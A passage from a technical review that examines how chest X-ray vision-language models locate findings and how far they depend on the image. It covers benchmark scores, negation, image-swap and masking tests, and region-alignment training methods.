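| CheXDet-10 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 48.4 | 22.4 |
| VinDr-CXR | 2.5 | 4.0 | 39.1 | 22.3 |
| CheXlocalize | 3.2 | 3.2 | 33.4 | 15.5 |
| SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

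Searching for the best threshold also affects the IoU scores of the two weaker models. CLIP and BiomedCLIP have identical IoU scores on both the pneumonia dataset (11.97%) and the pneumothorax dataset (1.64%), which is unlikely unless the best threshold was low enough to mark nearly the whole image. The IoU is then the share of the image that the finding covers, which is also the chance that a random point hits it. If this explanation is correct, CLIP did worse than chance on pneumonia, while CARZero scored seven times the chance level on pneumonia but only about three times on pneumothorax.

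Luo and colleagues also measured how much the choice of threshold matters by searching for the best one. Compared with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the best threshold raised the Dice score by 11.8 percentage points for DeViDe, another of the chest X-ray models, by 5.9 for CARZero, and by only 0.4 for BiomedCLIP.

Small findings were much harder to locate than large ones. On VinDr-CXR, CARZero's pointing score was 76% for cardiomegaly, 38% for nodules and masses, and 26% for calcifications. It scored only 2% for interstitial lung disease, which can spread through much of both lungs. Another model, MedKLIP, scored 41% on that finding, so the disease's spread alone can't explain CARZero's low score.

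CARZero's results for pneumothorax also varied with how the radiologists had marked it. Its pointing score was 6% on SIIM-ACR and 18% on CheXlocalize, where they traced outlines, but 33% to 43% on the three datasets where they drew boxes. A pneumothorax can be a thin, curved rim of air along the chest wall, and a box around it also contains much of the neighboring lung. A peak on that lung could therefore count as a hit with a box but a miss with an outline. Differences between the patients may also contribute to the gap in scores.

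Across the seven models, pointing scores rose with classification accuracy (R² = 0.92). Luo and colleagues conclude that better recognition usually brings better localization. However, seven is a small sample, and CLIP and BiomedCLIP, which did poorly at both tasks, probably account for much of the correlation. The correlation also did not hold for individual findings. Luo and colleagues note that models could recognise pneumothorax, calcifications and nodules well but still point to the wrong place.

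### Phrases and finding names give different rankings

Lian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the newest pointing scores on MS-CXR in *Concept-Guided Noisy Negative Suppression*. Their model, CoNNS, leaves out likely false negatives during contrastive training. They compared it with earlier models on report phrases from MS-CXR and finding names from CheXDet-10. XBench provides a second set of scores for three of the models.

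| Model | MS-CXR, phrases | CheXDet-10, names | CheXDet-10 in XBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNNS | 87.2% | 65.6% | – |
| RadZero | 84.4% | 62.2% | – |
| CARZero | 79.4% | 54.3% | 48.4% |
| BioViL-T | 71.9% | 35.1% | – |
| MedKLIP | 40.7% | 48.1% | 31.8% |
| KAD | 19.2% | 39.1% | 32.2% |

BioViL-T, a successor to BioViL, was far better than KAD at locating the regions that phrases describe, but slightly worse at locating findings from their names alone. BioViL-T was trained on the original wording of reports, which may explain its advantage on phrases. A good score with disease names therefore does not show that a model can locate what a report sentence describes.

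A model's score on the same dataset can vary between studies. MedKLIP's score on CheXDet-10 is 16 points lower in XBench than in the comparison by Lian and colleagues, who took some results from earlier papers. Differences in image resolution and query wording may explain the gap.

CoNNS's 2.8-point lead over RadZero on MS-CXR is small, equivalent to about five of the 167 test images. Lian and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but this measures variation across three training runs, not the choice of test images. A score of 87% on this test set has a standard error of about 2.6 points from sampling alone.

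Other recent papers use MS-CXR in ways that don't allow direct comparison. *AR-RRG* (2026) treats it as a detection task and reports average precision at IoU cutoffs of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. *Enhancing Medical Visual Grounding via Knowledge-guided Spatial Prompts* (2026) reports mean IoU and the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. These measures suit models that output boxes, some of which were trained on MS-CXR's own boxes.

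### Grounding with an image generator

Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz (2025), in *Generate to Ground*, located phrases with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by text. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a general diffusion model, on 162,651 image-report pairs from MIMIC-CXR. They used CXR-BERT from BioViL as the text encoder and kept it frozen.

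In a diffusion model, the text influences the image through cross-attention layers. Each layer computes a table of weights,

$$P = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *Q* has one row per image position, *K* has one row per word, and *d* is the length of each row. An entry of *P* shows how strongly one position draws on one word, so the column for "effusion" forms a map of where the model uses that word. In GLoRIA, the weights for each word add up to one over the image. Here the weights at each position add up to one over the words, so a word can have low weights everywhere.

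To ground a phrase, Nützel and colleagues add noise to the patient's radiograph and run the model on it with the phrase as guidance. They repeat this at different noise levels, starting from a fresh copy of the radiograph each time. They then discard the maps for words such as "the" and average the rest over words, layers and noise levels. In one example, the map for "consolidation" covered roughly the correct area, and the map for "right" was bright on the right side. Using more than about five noise levels brought little improvement.

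The table compares the resulting CNR with that of BioViL and BioViL-L, a version of BioViL with GLoRIA's local loss. The last row weights all eight findings equally.

| Finding | BioViL | BioViL-L | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.69 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| Consolidation | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| Edema | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| Lung opacity | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.57 |
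| Pleural effusion | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.65 |
| Pneumonia | 1.27 | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Average | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.41 |

The diffusion model was better on seven of the eight findings. Nützel and colleagues understate this lead in their summary by comparing their weighted average of 1.21 with BioViL-L's unweighted average of 1.14. But the training split they used may include some MS-CXR images, whereas Boecking and colleagues kept all of them out of BioViL's training data.

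Nützel and colleagues also report a mean IoU of 0.54, about twice BioViL's 0.27, but the two studies define this measure differently. Their description suggests that Nützel and colleagues average the IoU of the box with that of the background, which is large and easy to match. In one of their control runs, which used another text encoder, the maps were barely better than chance (CNR 0.12), yet the mean IoU was still 0.32. A random mask covering 40% of the image would score about the same if the box covered 10%, because its IoU would be about 0.09 for the box and 0.56 for the background. The CNR is the safer comparison because both studies use the same formula.

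Much of the improvement seems to come from the text encoder. With the standard CLIP text encoder, the same kind of model had a weighted average CNR of 0.72. CXR-BERT had already learned to match reports to chest radiographs as part of BioViL, so the result does not show that a model can learn where findings are from image generation alone.

Pneumothorax remained difficult, and Nützel and colleagues suggest this is because its shape and position vary. They also tried merging the phrase's map with two others, one from running the model on pure noise and one from the marker at the start of the phrase. This raised the average CNR from 1.21 to 1.26 but lowered it for pneumothorax from 0.45 to 0.28. They treat the start marker's map as a signal from the image alone, which is doubtful because BioViL uses the same marker in CXR-BERT to summarise the whole phrase.

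### How far a habitual position goes

Some findings nearly always appear in the same place, so a model can score well on them without examining the individual scan. Qiu tested for this in heatmaps from chest X-ray classifiers by comparing each predicted box with same-sized copies placed at a shifted position, a random position and the centre of the image. If the heatmaps respond to the finding itself, the predicted boxes should score higher than all three copies.

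On ChestX-ray14, a prediction counted as correct if at least 10% of the predicted box lay inside the radiologist's box. Heatmaps from one standard method averaged 49% correct over eight findings, but the best of the moved copies reached 39%. For cardiomegaly, a moved copy was correct every time. Two standard heatmap methods beat the copies on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the method and the overlap measure.

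Radiologists did better on this test than the standard heatmaps, so it is not impossibly hard. On CheXlocalize, Qiu treated the outlines from one group of radiologists as predictions and those from another group as the correct answers. The first group's outlines beat the moved copies on four to seven of the seven or eight findings tested, while the standard heatmaps did so on two or three.

The same problem probably affects the scores of vision-language models, which Qiu did not test. For example, CARZero scored 99% on pointing for cardiomegaly on ChestX-ray14, but a fixed point at the usual center of the heart might do nearly as well. Covering the marked region, or changing "left" to "right" in the phrase, would test more directly whether the map depends on the scan and the words.

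### What boxes leave out

Drawing a box around a finding assumes that it has clear borders. Prakash, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CheXTemporal*, had radiologists mark findings on pairs of earlier and later radiographs but did not ask for boxes for edema, because it is too diffuse. MS-CXR does have boxes for edema. *Segmentation of Pulmonary Opacification in Chest CT Scans of COVID-19 Patients* (2020) describes a similar problem on CT. Twelve experts outlined lung opacities on the same 43 slices and generally focused on the same regions, but they disagreed about the borders, so the IoU between their outlines was poor.

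In MS-CXR, 22–24% of phrases have more than one box, as with an opacity in both lungs. The pointing game gives full credit if the map's peak falls inside any of them, so a map that misses one lung can still count as correct. A stricter measure requires the right number of boxes, each with an IoU of at least 0.5. On this measure, AGPT, a model that always outputs one box, was correct for 73% of single-box phrases and none of the multi-box phrases. MedGrounder, a model by Zhang and colleagues that can output several boxes, was correct for 65% of single-box phrases and 27% of multi-box phrases.

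MedGrounder's scores also depended heavily on exact borders. For lung opacity, it met the strict standard for only 17% of phrases, but it scored 73% on a more lenient measure that requires only the centre of a predicted box to fall inside a marked region. The model often found roughly the right place but drew a box that didn't closely match the marked one.

Radiologists often draw different boxes too. When a second radiologist independently marked the same findings for CheXTemporal, the mean IoU with the original boxes was 0.43. A test that requires an IoU of 0.5 would therefore count many of the second radiologist's boxes as errors. On CheXlocalize, Qiu found that the outlines from one group of radiologists typically covered only 68% of the area the other group marked, although both had the same instructions. Even if the smaller outline lies entirely inside the larger one, the IoU can't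 exceed 0.68.

Some boxes are inaccurate. An experienced radiologist who reviewed boxes in ChestX-ray14 for *Learning Hierarchical Attention for Weakly-supervised Chest X-Ray Abnormality Localization and Diagnosis* (2021) found that some enclosed large unrelated areas and others were missing. Radiologists may also disagree about what to call a finding. *CheXthought* (2026) attributes most disagreement in its data to vaguely defined labels rather than to rare diseases.

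A model that learns one dataset's conventions for drawing boxes can score lower on another. Zhang and colleagues trained MedGrounder on MS-CXR alone and then on MS-CXR together with PadChest-GR, a Spanish dataset. The extra data lowered its strict score on MS-CXR by 36 points for pleural effusion and 25 points for atelectasis. For both findings, the average box is in a different place in each dataset. The score for cardiomegaly, whose boxes are in nearly the same place in both, was unaffected.

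## Do outputs change when the words or the image change?

A similarity map can cover the correct region even if the phrase had no influence on it. Suppose each lung takes up a quarter of a radiograph, and a model's map is equally bright over both lungs and dark elsewhere, whatever the text. For a phrase about the left lung, a random point inside that lung is brighter than two thirds of the points outside it and ties with the rest, which lie in the right lung. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.83, and a reader might find the map convincing.

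An intervention (a deliberate change to the text or the image) exposes the problem. If researchers change "left" to "right" in the phrase but keep the box on the left lung, this model's AUC stays at 0.83. The AUC of a model that highlights only the lung named in the phrase would fall from 1 to 0.33.

A correct answer does not prove that a model used the image. A model that answers "yes" to every question about cardiomegaly is right for every patient who has it, and only a radiograph with a normal heart would reveal the error. A good test also includes changes to the image or the wording that should not affect the answer, because a model whose answers change at random is not using the image properly either.

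### GLoRIA's maps barely respond to the words

In an early test from 2022, McInerney and colleagues compared GLoRIA's sentence maps with boxes from Chest ImaGenome and found an AUC of 0.69. They then swapped "left" and "right", replaced sentences with random ones from elsewhere in the dataset, and shuffled the boxes among the sentences of each report. Each change should have lowered the AUC, especially in the cases selected to test that change, such as sentences about only one lung for the left-right swap. None changed it much. The AUC fell clearly only when they replaced the boxes with boxes from other patients' images, so the maps seemed to depend mainly on the image.

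One radiologist also rated the maps for 50 cases on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 3.1 for how much of the relevant region they covered, 1.8 for how much of the highlighted area was relevant, and 1.7 for how intuitive they were. GLoRIA's original training on another hospital's data is unlikely to be the main cause of the problem, since retraining it on MIMIC-CXR lowered the AUC to 0.56.

McInerney and colleagues then tried several ways to fix the retrained model. The last column shows how often the model's local similarity score was higher for a sentence from the patient's own report than for a random one.

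| Version | AUC against boxes | Chose the true sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.558 | 70.2% |
| Random words hidden during training | 0.614 | 78.9% |
| Option to attend to no region | 0.570 | 67.3% |
| Fine-tuned on 30 annotated examples | 0.639 | 67.2% |
| Trained on randomly paired sentences | 0.389 | 51.4% |

Apart from the original GLoRIA, the version fine-tuned on 30 examples with boxes had the highest AUC, although it required another 30 to decide when to stop training. It also responded most to the left-right swap. The original GLoRIA had a higher AUC, 0.69, but was less sensitive to the wording.

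Hiding words produced the best results for choosing sentences, but the maps still changed fairly little when the text changed. A model can therefore choose the right sentence for a scan without locating what the sentence describes.

McInerney and colleagues added an extra vector that words could attend to instead of any image region. The radiologist rated this version's maps the most intuitive. The model used the extra vector less when the image contained an abnormality.

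### Left, right and expected anatomy

Vision-language models can answer questions based on typical anatomy instead of the image. In *Your other Left!*, Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025) asked four general models questions such as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" about abdominal CT slices. They randomly rotated and flipped the slices so that knowing the usual anatomy would not help, and told the models to answer from the image. All four scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

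GPT-4o's answers about left and right were correct for the displayed image 50.6% of the time but matched normal anatomy 75.7% of the time. The other three models' answers matched normal anatomy only 49% to 57% of the time, so the evidence that those models rely on normal anatomy is much weaker.

Wolf and colleagues placed letters, numbers or coloured dots on the organs to test whether the models could compare positions at all. The best accuracy was 60% when the questions contained both the organ names and the markers, but GPT-4o's accuracy exceeded 85% when they mentioned only the markers. Because the task was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the organ names led GPT-4o to answer according to the expected anatomy. These are general models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer or medical models may behave differently.

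Chest radiographs add another difficulty because the patient's right side appears on the left of the image. *MedGround* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to check training examples, found that the model sometimes rejected valid references to left or right. Reminding it of the viewing convention raised the share of examples it accepted from 88.95% to 97.22%. This increase alone does not show that the model's judgement improved, because the reminder might also have made it accept more errors. Repeating the test with "left" and "right" deliberately swapped would show whether it did.

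### Does "no" reverse the meaning?

If a dual encoder ignores the word "no", it gives "There is no effusion" the same similarity to each scan as "There is an effusion". Scans with an effusion then score highest for both sentences, and the AUC for recognising absence is 1 minus the AUC for recognising presence. *Bi-MCQ* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested three chest X-ray models with both kinds of sentence on ChestX-ray14. The last column below gives the AUC for absence that each model would have if it ignored "no" completely.

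| Model | "There is X" | "There is no X" | If "no" had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARZero | 0.811 | 0.429 | 0.189 |
| MedKLIP | 0.687 | 0.340 | 0.313 |
| KAD | 0.788 | 0.242 | 0.212 |

MedKLIP and KAD score far below chance on negated sentences, although Kim and Lee describe the results as near chance. Both models score close to what they would if they ignored "no" entirely. CARZero responds to the word, but too weakly to rank most scans correctly.

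Kim and Lee then fine-tuned the models on multiple-choice questions with affirmative and negated statements as competing options. This raised CARZero's AUC for absence to 0.836 on ChestX-ray14, and from 0.393 to 0.811 on PadChest, a Spanish dataset not used in the fine-tuning. MedKLIP improved just as clearly on ChestX-ray14 but barely changed on PadChest, from 0.480 to 0.490. These results cover only short statements, so the models may still have trouble with longer report sentences.

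Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, compared negated sentences with affirmative ones that mean the same thing, such as "no cardiomegaly" and "normal heart size". They wrote pairs of multiple-choice questions for 6,965 chest X-ray studies that differed only in this wording. All seven medical dual encoders they tested did worse on the negated version. Some of the substitutes are inexact, such as "aerated alveoli" for "no pneumonia", because a patient without pneumonia can still have fluid in the alveoli (the lung's air sacs) from pulmonary edema. Such mismatches would tend to lower scores on the affirmative version, so they probably do not explain the gap.

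They also intervened inside CLIP's text encoder to find where it processes negation. They took a correct caption and its opposite, such as "no edema" and "severe edema", and replaced the correct caption's internal vector at layer ℓ and word position *p* with the one from the opposite caption. If $S$ is the image's similarity to the correct caption, $S'$ its similarity to the opposite caption, and $S^{\ell,p}$ the similarity after the replacement, the causal tracing effect is

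$$\mathrm{CTE}(\ell,p) = \frac{S - S^{\ell,p}}{S - S'}$$

With similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.24, the effect is 0.06/0.10, so 60% of the difference between the captions passes through that position. In CLIP, the effect was concentrated in the first four layers.

Abbasi and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP with larger updates to the layers that had the strongest effect. This reduced the gap between affirmative and negated wording from 15.4 to 2.8 percentage points, while standard fine-tuning reduced it to 9.8. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the layer weighting, because the standard version also left out training sets in which several similar claims compete.

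The training data included changes in location and severity as well as presence. On a test with one true statement among five to seven candidates, the fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy from 24.6% to 55.6% and BioMedCLIP's from 46.5% to 52.7%. Both models were still wrong almost half the time.

### Swapping the radiograph

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept the question fixed and changed the radiograph. They used 2,548 yes-or-no questions from three sources:

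- 452 questions come from MS-CXR and concern findings that are always present and have a radiologist's box.
- 1,400 come from MIMIC-CXR, with 50 positive and 50 negative cases for each of 13 findings, plus 100 normal studies.
- 696 ask whether a report sentence describes the radiograph. In 576 of these, the sentence contains a deliberately inserted error.

They tested five vision-language models, two language models that receive only the question, and one vision-only reference. The vision-only reference combines a frozen image encoder, RAD-DINO, with a separate linear classifier for each finding.

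For the questions about findings, two swaps replace the radiograph with another patient's. The new radiograph has either the same label for the finding or the opposite one. Let $F_{opp}$ be the opposite-label flip rate, the share of originally correct answers that change under the opposite-label swap, and $F_{same}$ the share that change under the same-label swap. The swap specificity premium is

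$$\mathrm{SSP} = F_{opp} - F_{same}$$

A perfect system would change every answer under the first swap and none under the second, giving it a premium of 100 percentage points. A system that ignores the image has a premium of 0, and so does one that changes its answers equally often under both swaps.

For the MS-CXR questions, Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the radiologist's box with a black rectangle. The causal grounding rate is the share of correct answers that change as a result. The table gives the premium in percentage points and all other values as percentages.

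| System | Accuracy | Opposite-label flip rate | Changes, same label | Premium | Causal grounding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vision-language models* | | | | | |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 53.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 48.4 | 25.7 | 22.7 | 17.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 53.5 | 23.9 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 15.0 | 13.6 | 1.4 | 40.0 |
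| *Text only* | | | | | |
| MedGemma-27B-text | 55.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 40.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Vision only* | | | | | |
| RAD-DINO reference | 72.2 | 59.5 | 17.7 | 41.8 | 6.3 |

The reference's accuracy is measured only on the 1,852 questions about findings because it can't process sentences. Mistral's causal grounding rate is based on only 25 correct answers.

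LLaVA-Med received the radiograph but answered "yes" every time. Mistral's answers changed about as often whether or not the label changed. The other three vision-language models and the reference used the image. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the swaps with 1,380 questions from CheXpert, and each system behaved as it had before.

MedGemma-27B-text was more accurate than LLaVA-Med and Mistral, even though it never received a radiograph. It scored 91.8% on the MS-CXR questions, and it beat Gemma-4 by 4.5 points on the ones both models answered. The correct answer in MS-CXR is always "yes", and MedGemma-27B-text answered "yes" to 92.6% of all questions about findings. Its accuracy fell to 46.4% on the MIMIC-CXR questions, where the correct answer is slightly more often "no".

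Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on "yes" cases and accuracy on "no" cases, removes this advantage. On questions that require the image, balanced accuracy was 53.0% for MedGemma-27B-text, 63.4% for Gemma-4 and 57.4% for MedGemma-1.5.

Two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on questions about a separate balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists saw the images at 512 × 512 pixels and the systems at 224 × 224, which may account for part of the difference. The systems that use the image fell behind mainly on patients without the finding, answering "yes" in 40% to 49% of those cases.

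Lotfinia and colleagues emphasise that reversing the label left roughly half of the correct answers unchanged, even in the systems that use the image. This does not show that all of the unchanged answers come from the text, because the vision-only reference, which never receives the question, also keeps 40.5% of its answers.

This is because the swaps also measure how well a system recognises findings. An answer is correct for the new radiograph if it changes under the opposite-label swap or stays the same under the same-label swap. The average accuracy on the replacement radiographs is therefore (1 + SSP)/2, with the premium written as a fraction, which gives 71% for the reference and 65% for Gemma-4. A system that always uses the image but often misreads it will also have a low premium. Errors in the labels, which software extracted from reports, reduce it further.

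Removing the image is a less reliable test than swapping it. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the radiographs with noise or a photograph of a cat, the three vision-language models that use the image said "no" whenever they answered, so their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were "no". Gemma-4 declined most of the questions about the cat, typically responding "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

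### Why does hiding the finding change so few answers?

The vision-only reference follows the labels of swapped radiographs best, with a premium of 41.8 points. But hiding the marked region changed only 6.3% of its correct answers, compared with 17.5% to 33.5% for the vision-language models that use the image.

This is likely because evidence remains elsewhere in the radiograph. The rectangle hides only the marked region, whereas a swap replaces everything in the image, including medical devices, other diseases and the patient's position. A classifier that recognises pneumothorax partly from a chest tube would respond to the swap but could keep its answer when only the air is hidden. Lotfinia and colleagues found premiums of 16.1 to 33.5 points when they considered only swaps between radiographs taken from the same direction, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 for all swaps. Some of the original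 premium may therefore reflect how the radiograph was taken.

Radiologists can also often answer correctly without seeing the marked region. Hiding it changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. They were told to judge from the rest of the image if a rectangle covered the relevant part, so a low rate of changed answers does not necessarily indicate poor reading.

Inaccurate boxes account for some of this. Two radiologists reviewed 120 boxes, and one judged 58 accurate while the other judged 47 accurate. On cases whose boxes one of the radiologists had judged accurate, the two radiologists' rates rose to 62.2% and 24.4%. Some findings also have several boxes, only one of which was hidden, but this had little effect on the reference's rate, which was still only 7.4% for findings with a single box.

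The systems' default answers may also contribute. Every MS-CXR finding is present, so the causal grounding rate counts only changes from "yes" to "no". The reference answered "yes" to 77% of the questions when shown a noise image and 84% when shown the cat, while the vision-language models that use the image answered "no". If a rectangle removes the evidence, the reference may default to "yes" and keep its correct answer, while the others default to "no" and appear better grounded.

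Counting only changed answers also misses smaller effects. If hiding a finding lowers the reference's probability of "yes" from 95% to 60%, its answer stays the same. The 27 answers that changed had an average confidence of 68.7% beforehand, compared with 91.2% for the rest. Measuring the change in probability would show how much the reference depends on the region.

Black rectangles are unusual in radiographs, so they could change a vision-language model's answers regardless of what they cover. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also tested a rectangle of the same size placed elsewhere, usually at the mirrored position in the other half of the chest. The last column gives the difference between the two effects, calculated on cases with answers under both conditions.

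| System | Marked region hidden | Other region hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 19.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 4.0 |
| RAD-DINO reference | 6.3% | 2.8% | 3.5 |

After this correction, Qwen3-VL depends on the marked region hardly more than the reference does. Gemma-4 and MedGemma-1.5 still depend on it far more, so artefacts explain only part of the difference. The method can also overcorrect, since the mirrored rectangle may cover the same disease in the other lung. For edema, which usually affects both lungs, covering the mirrored rectangle changed between a third and 58% of the vision-language models' correct answers.

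The reference's results seem to conflict with those of XBench, where dual encoders that recognised findings better also located them better. XBench measured where a map is brightest, whereas hiding a region tests whether the answer depends on it. A model could locate an effusion and still recognise it from other signs when the marked region is hidden. Four systems are also too few to establish a relationship in either direction. Editing radiographs to remove only the finding would be a cleaner test, because it would avoid both the black rectangles and other differences between patients.

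### When a report contradicts the image

Text can influence a model even more when the model receives a report along with the scan. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) gave six vision-language models chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR with their reports and asked whether each radiograph was normal. They then replaced either the report or the image with one from a patient with the opposite label.

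The negative flip rate is the share of all cases in which a correct answer becomes wrong after the report or image is swapped. Swapping the report produced a rate above 0.75 for Qwen-2 VL, so this model must have been right in more than 75% of cases before the swap and in less than 25% afterwards. Swapping the image had little effect on the models' performance. Many models also did well with the report alone but much worse with the image alone. The two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, were also affected, although the effect was smaller for LLaVA-Med.

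The models relied on the text, which can be reasonable. A radiologist wrote the report after examining the scan, and the labels come from the report, so a model could answer correctly before the swap without using the image. The results are more worrying when the text could be wrong or belong to another patient. A useful follow-up would ask the models whether the report and the image agree, since a model that detected a contradiction could warn the doctor.

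Restrepo and colleagues also show an example in which attention to the image stays nearly constant across output words, while attention to the text varies. They take this as a sign that the image has little influence, but the swaps are much stronger evidence, because constant attention could still carry information.

### Attention in medical models

Attention is still useful for large comparisons because measuring it takes little compute. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used it to examine eight medical vision-language models, explaining that perturbation tests would require rerunning the model for every altered image. Their dataset, VGMED, has about 28,000 questions on 13,962 medical images from over 40 public collections. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and clinicians checked that answering them requires looking at the marked region.

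The attention ratio is the share of attention inside a box divided by the share of the image that the box covers. If a box covers 10% of the image and receives 30% of the attention, the ratio is 3. All eight models, as well as the general model LLaVA-v1.5, had lower ratios on medical images than on everyday photos.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the failure is specific to medical images, because the same models attend to the right regions in photos. However, different box sizes could affect this comparison, since a box that covers 10% of the image allows a ratio of at most 10, while one that covers half allows at most 2.

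They also propose VGRefine, which blocks attention to image regions that the model's most visually sensitive attention heads largely ignore. It improved results on six question-answering benchmarks without further training. But because it uses the model's attention to choose which regions to block, it could block a finding that the model has overlooked.

### Higher accuracy with less response to the image

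Fine-tuning can raise a model's accuracy while making it less responsive to the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had no medical fine-tuning. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, one on text-only medical questions and the other on questions with images. Each version answered 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks, with the correct image, a plain grey image, and a random image from the same benchmark.

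Image sensitivity is the share of answers that change when the random image replaces the correct one.

| Version | Accuracy | Accuracy with random images | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical fine-tuning | 56.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

The accuracy gain from training with images is only nine questions out of 400, which could easily be chance. The drop in image sensitivity is more credible because it is more than twice its standard error.

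The clearest evidence comes from PMC-VQA, which supplied the image-based training questions. On its test questions, training raised accuracy from 50% to 57% with the correct images, but from 25% to 44% with random ones. The model had evidently learned to guess many answers from the wording of the questions.

Two patients can both have a normal liver, in which case the answer should not change when their images are swapped. Zafar and colleagues don't control for this, so they go too far when they conclude that the 60.2% of answers that stayed the same ignore the image entirely. Lotfinia and colleagues do control for it, by using same-label and opposite-label swaps.

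On VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, training with images lowered image sensitivity from 43% to 29% but widened the gap between accuracy with correct and random images from 9 to 17 points. Zafar and colleagues suggest that better text shortcuts could explain the wider gap, but an answer based only on text is the same for both images and so adds nothing to the gap. If the difference is real in a sample of 100 questions, it is more likely that the model changed fewer answers but benefited more often from the correct image.

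Zafar and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning. Between 68% and 74% of responses described something supposedly visible in the image. In 38% to 43% of all responses, the reasoning included such a description, but the model gave the same answer when shown a random image. Some of these descriptions may have been accurate, since the answer could be the same for both images.

Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, an account of the same study, includes an example that pairs the question of whether the liver is normal with a random chest X-ray instead of an abdominal CT scan. The answer from the version trained on text included a warning that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for assessing the liver, but still described the liver as normal. The version trained on images and text detected the mismatch and declined to answer, although it had the lowest image sensitivity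 overall.

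## Which training methods tie sentences to image regions?

Image-report pairs do not record which sentence describes which region. Some training methods infer this link from the pairs themselves or from the wording of the reports. Others use boxes drawn by radiologists, recordings of their eye movements, or the output of another model.

### Inferring the link from image-report pairs

GLoRIA's local loss compares the words of a report with the regions of different patients' scans. In 2023, Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal (2023), in *LIMITR*, added a comparison within each patient's own pair. As in GLoRIA, each word has a vector $t_j$ and a summary $u_j$ of the image, in which the regions most similar to the word have the most weight. The added "internal" loss trains the model to match each word to its own summary among those of all W words in the report:

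$$\ell_j = -\log\frac{\exp(s(t_j,u_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{W}\exp(s(t_j,u_i)/\tau)}$$

Here *s* is a matching score. If "effusion" and "heart" put the same weights on the regions, their summaries are identical and the model can't match each summary to its word. The loss therefore favours different regions for different words, but it creates false negatives. All four words in "small right pleural effusion" describe one region, and the loss pushes "small" away from the summary for "effusion".

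On MS-CXR, LIMITR averaged a CNR of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for BioViL-L. It was better on pneumothorax (1.01 against 0.74) and cardiomegaly (1.18 against 0.95) but worse on pleural effusion (1.24 against 1.50). Dawidowicz and colleagues drew their validation and test sets at random from MIMIC-CXR and trained on the remaining 205,000 studies, which probably included most MS-CXR images. BioViL's training data excluded those images, so the comparison may favour LIMITR.

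With all three losses (global, internal and one that compares patients), R@1 from image to report was 36.1%. Removing any one of them lowered it to between 31.8% and 33.3%. These ablations measured only retrieval, so it is unclear which loss improved the similarity maps.

LIMITR also adds each patch's coordinates to its vector, which should help with position words like "right". On frontal images alone, this raised image-to-report R@1 by 1.6 points but lowered report-to-image R@1 by 1.7 points. The coordinates could also let a model link "cardiomegaly" to the heart's usual position, regardless of the heart's size.

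### Sentences instead of words

Wang and colleagues match whole sentences to the image with pathological-level cross-modal alignment (PCMA). The method averages the word vectors of each sentence *k* into a sentence vector $s_k$. The model also learns 12 query vectors, which are the same for every scan. Each query attends to the image patches and produces an observation vector $o_j$. No labels specify what each query should attend to.

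Cross-attention then connects the two sides:

$$\alpha_{jk} = \frac{\exp(o_j\cdot s_k/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_m \exp(o_j\cdot s_m/\sqrt{D})}, \qquad c_j = \sum_k \alpha_{jk}\,s_k$$

The vector $c_j$ summarises the sentences most similar to observation *j*, and *D* is the length of the vectors. A contrastive loss trains each $o_j$ to match its own $c_j$ better than it matches the $c$ vectors of the other 11 queries. A second loss starts from the sentences and gives more weight to those that contribute most to the report's overall embedding.

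All these comparisons stay within one patient's scan and report, so another patient's similar report can't become a false negative. However, Wang and colleagues join the findings and impression sections, which often state the same finding, so the second loss treats the repeated sentence as a mismatch.

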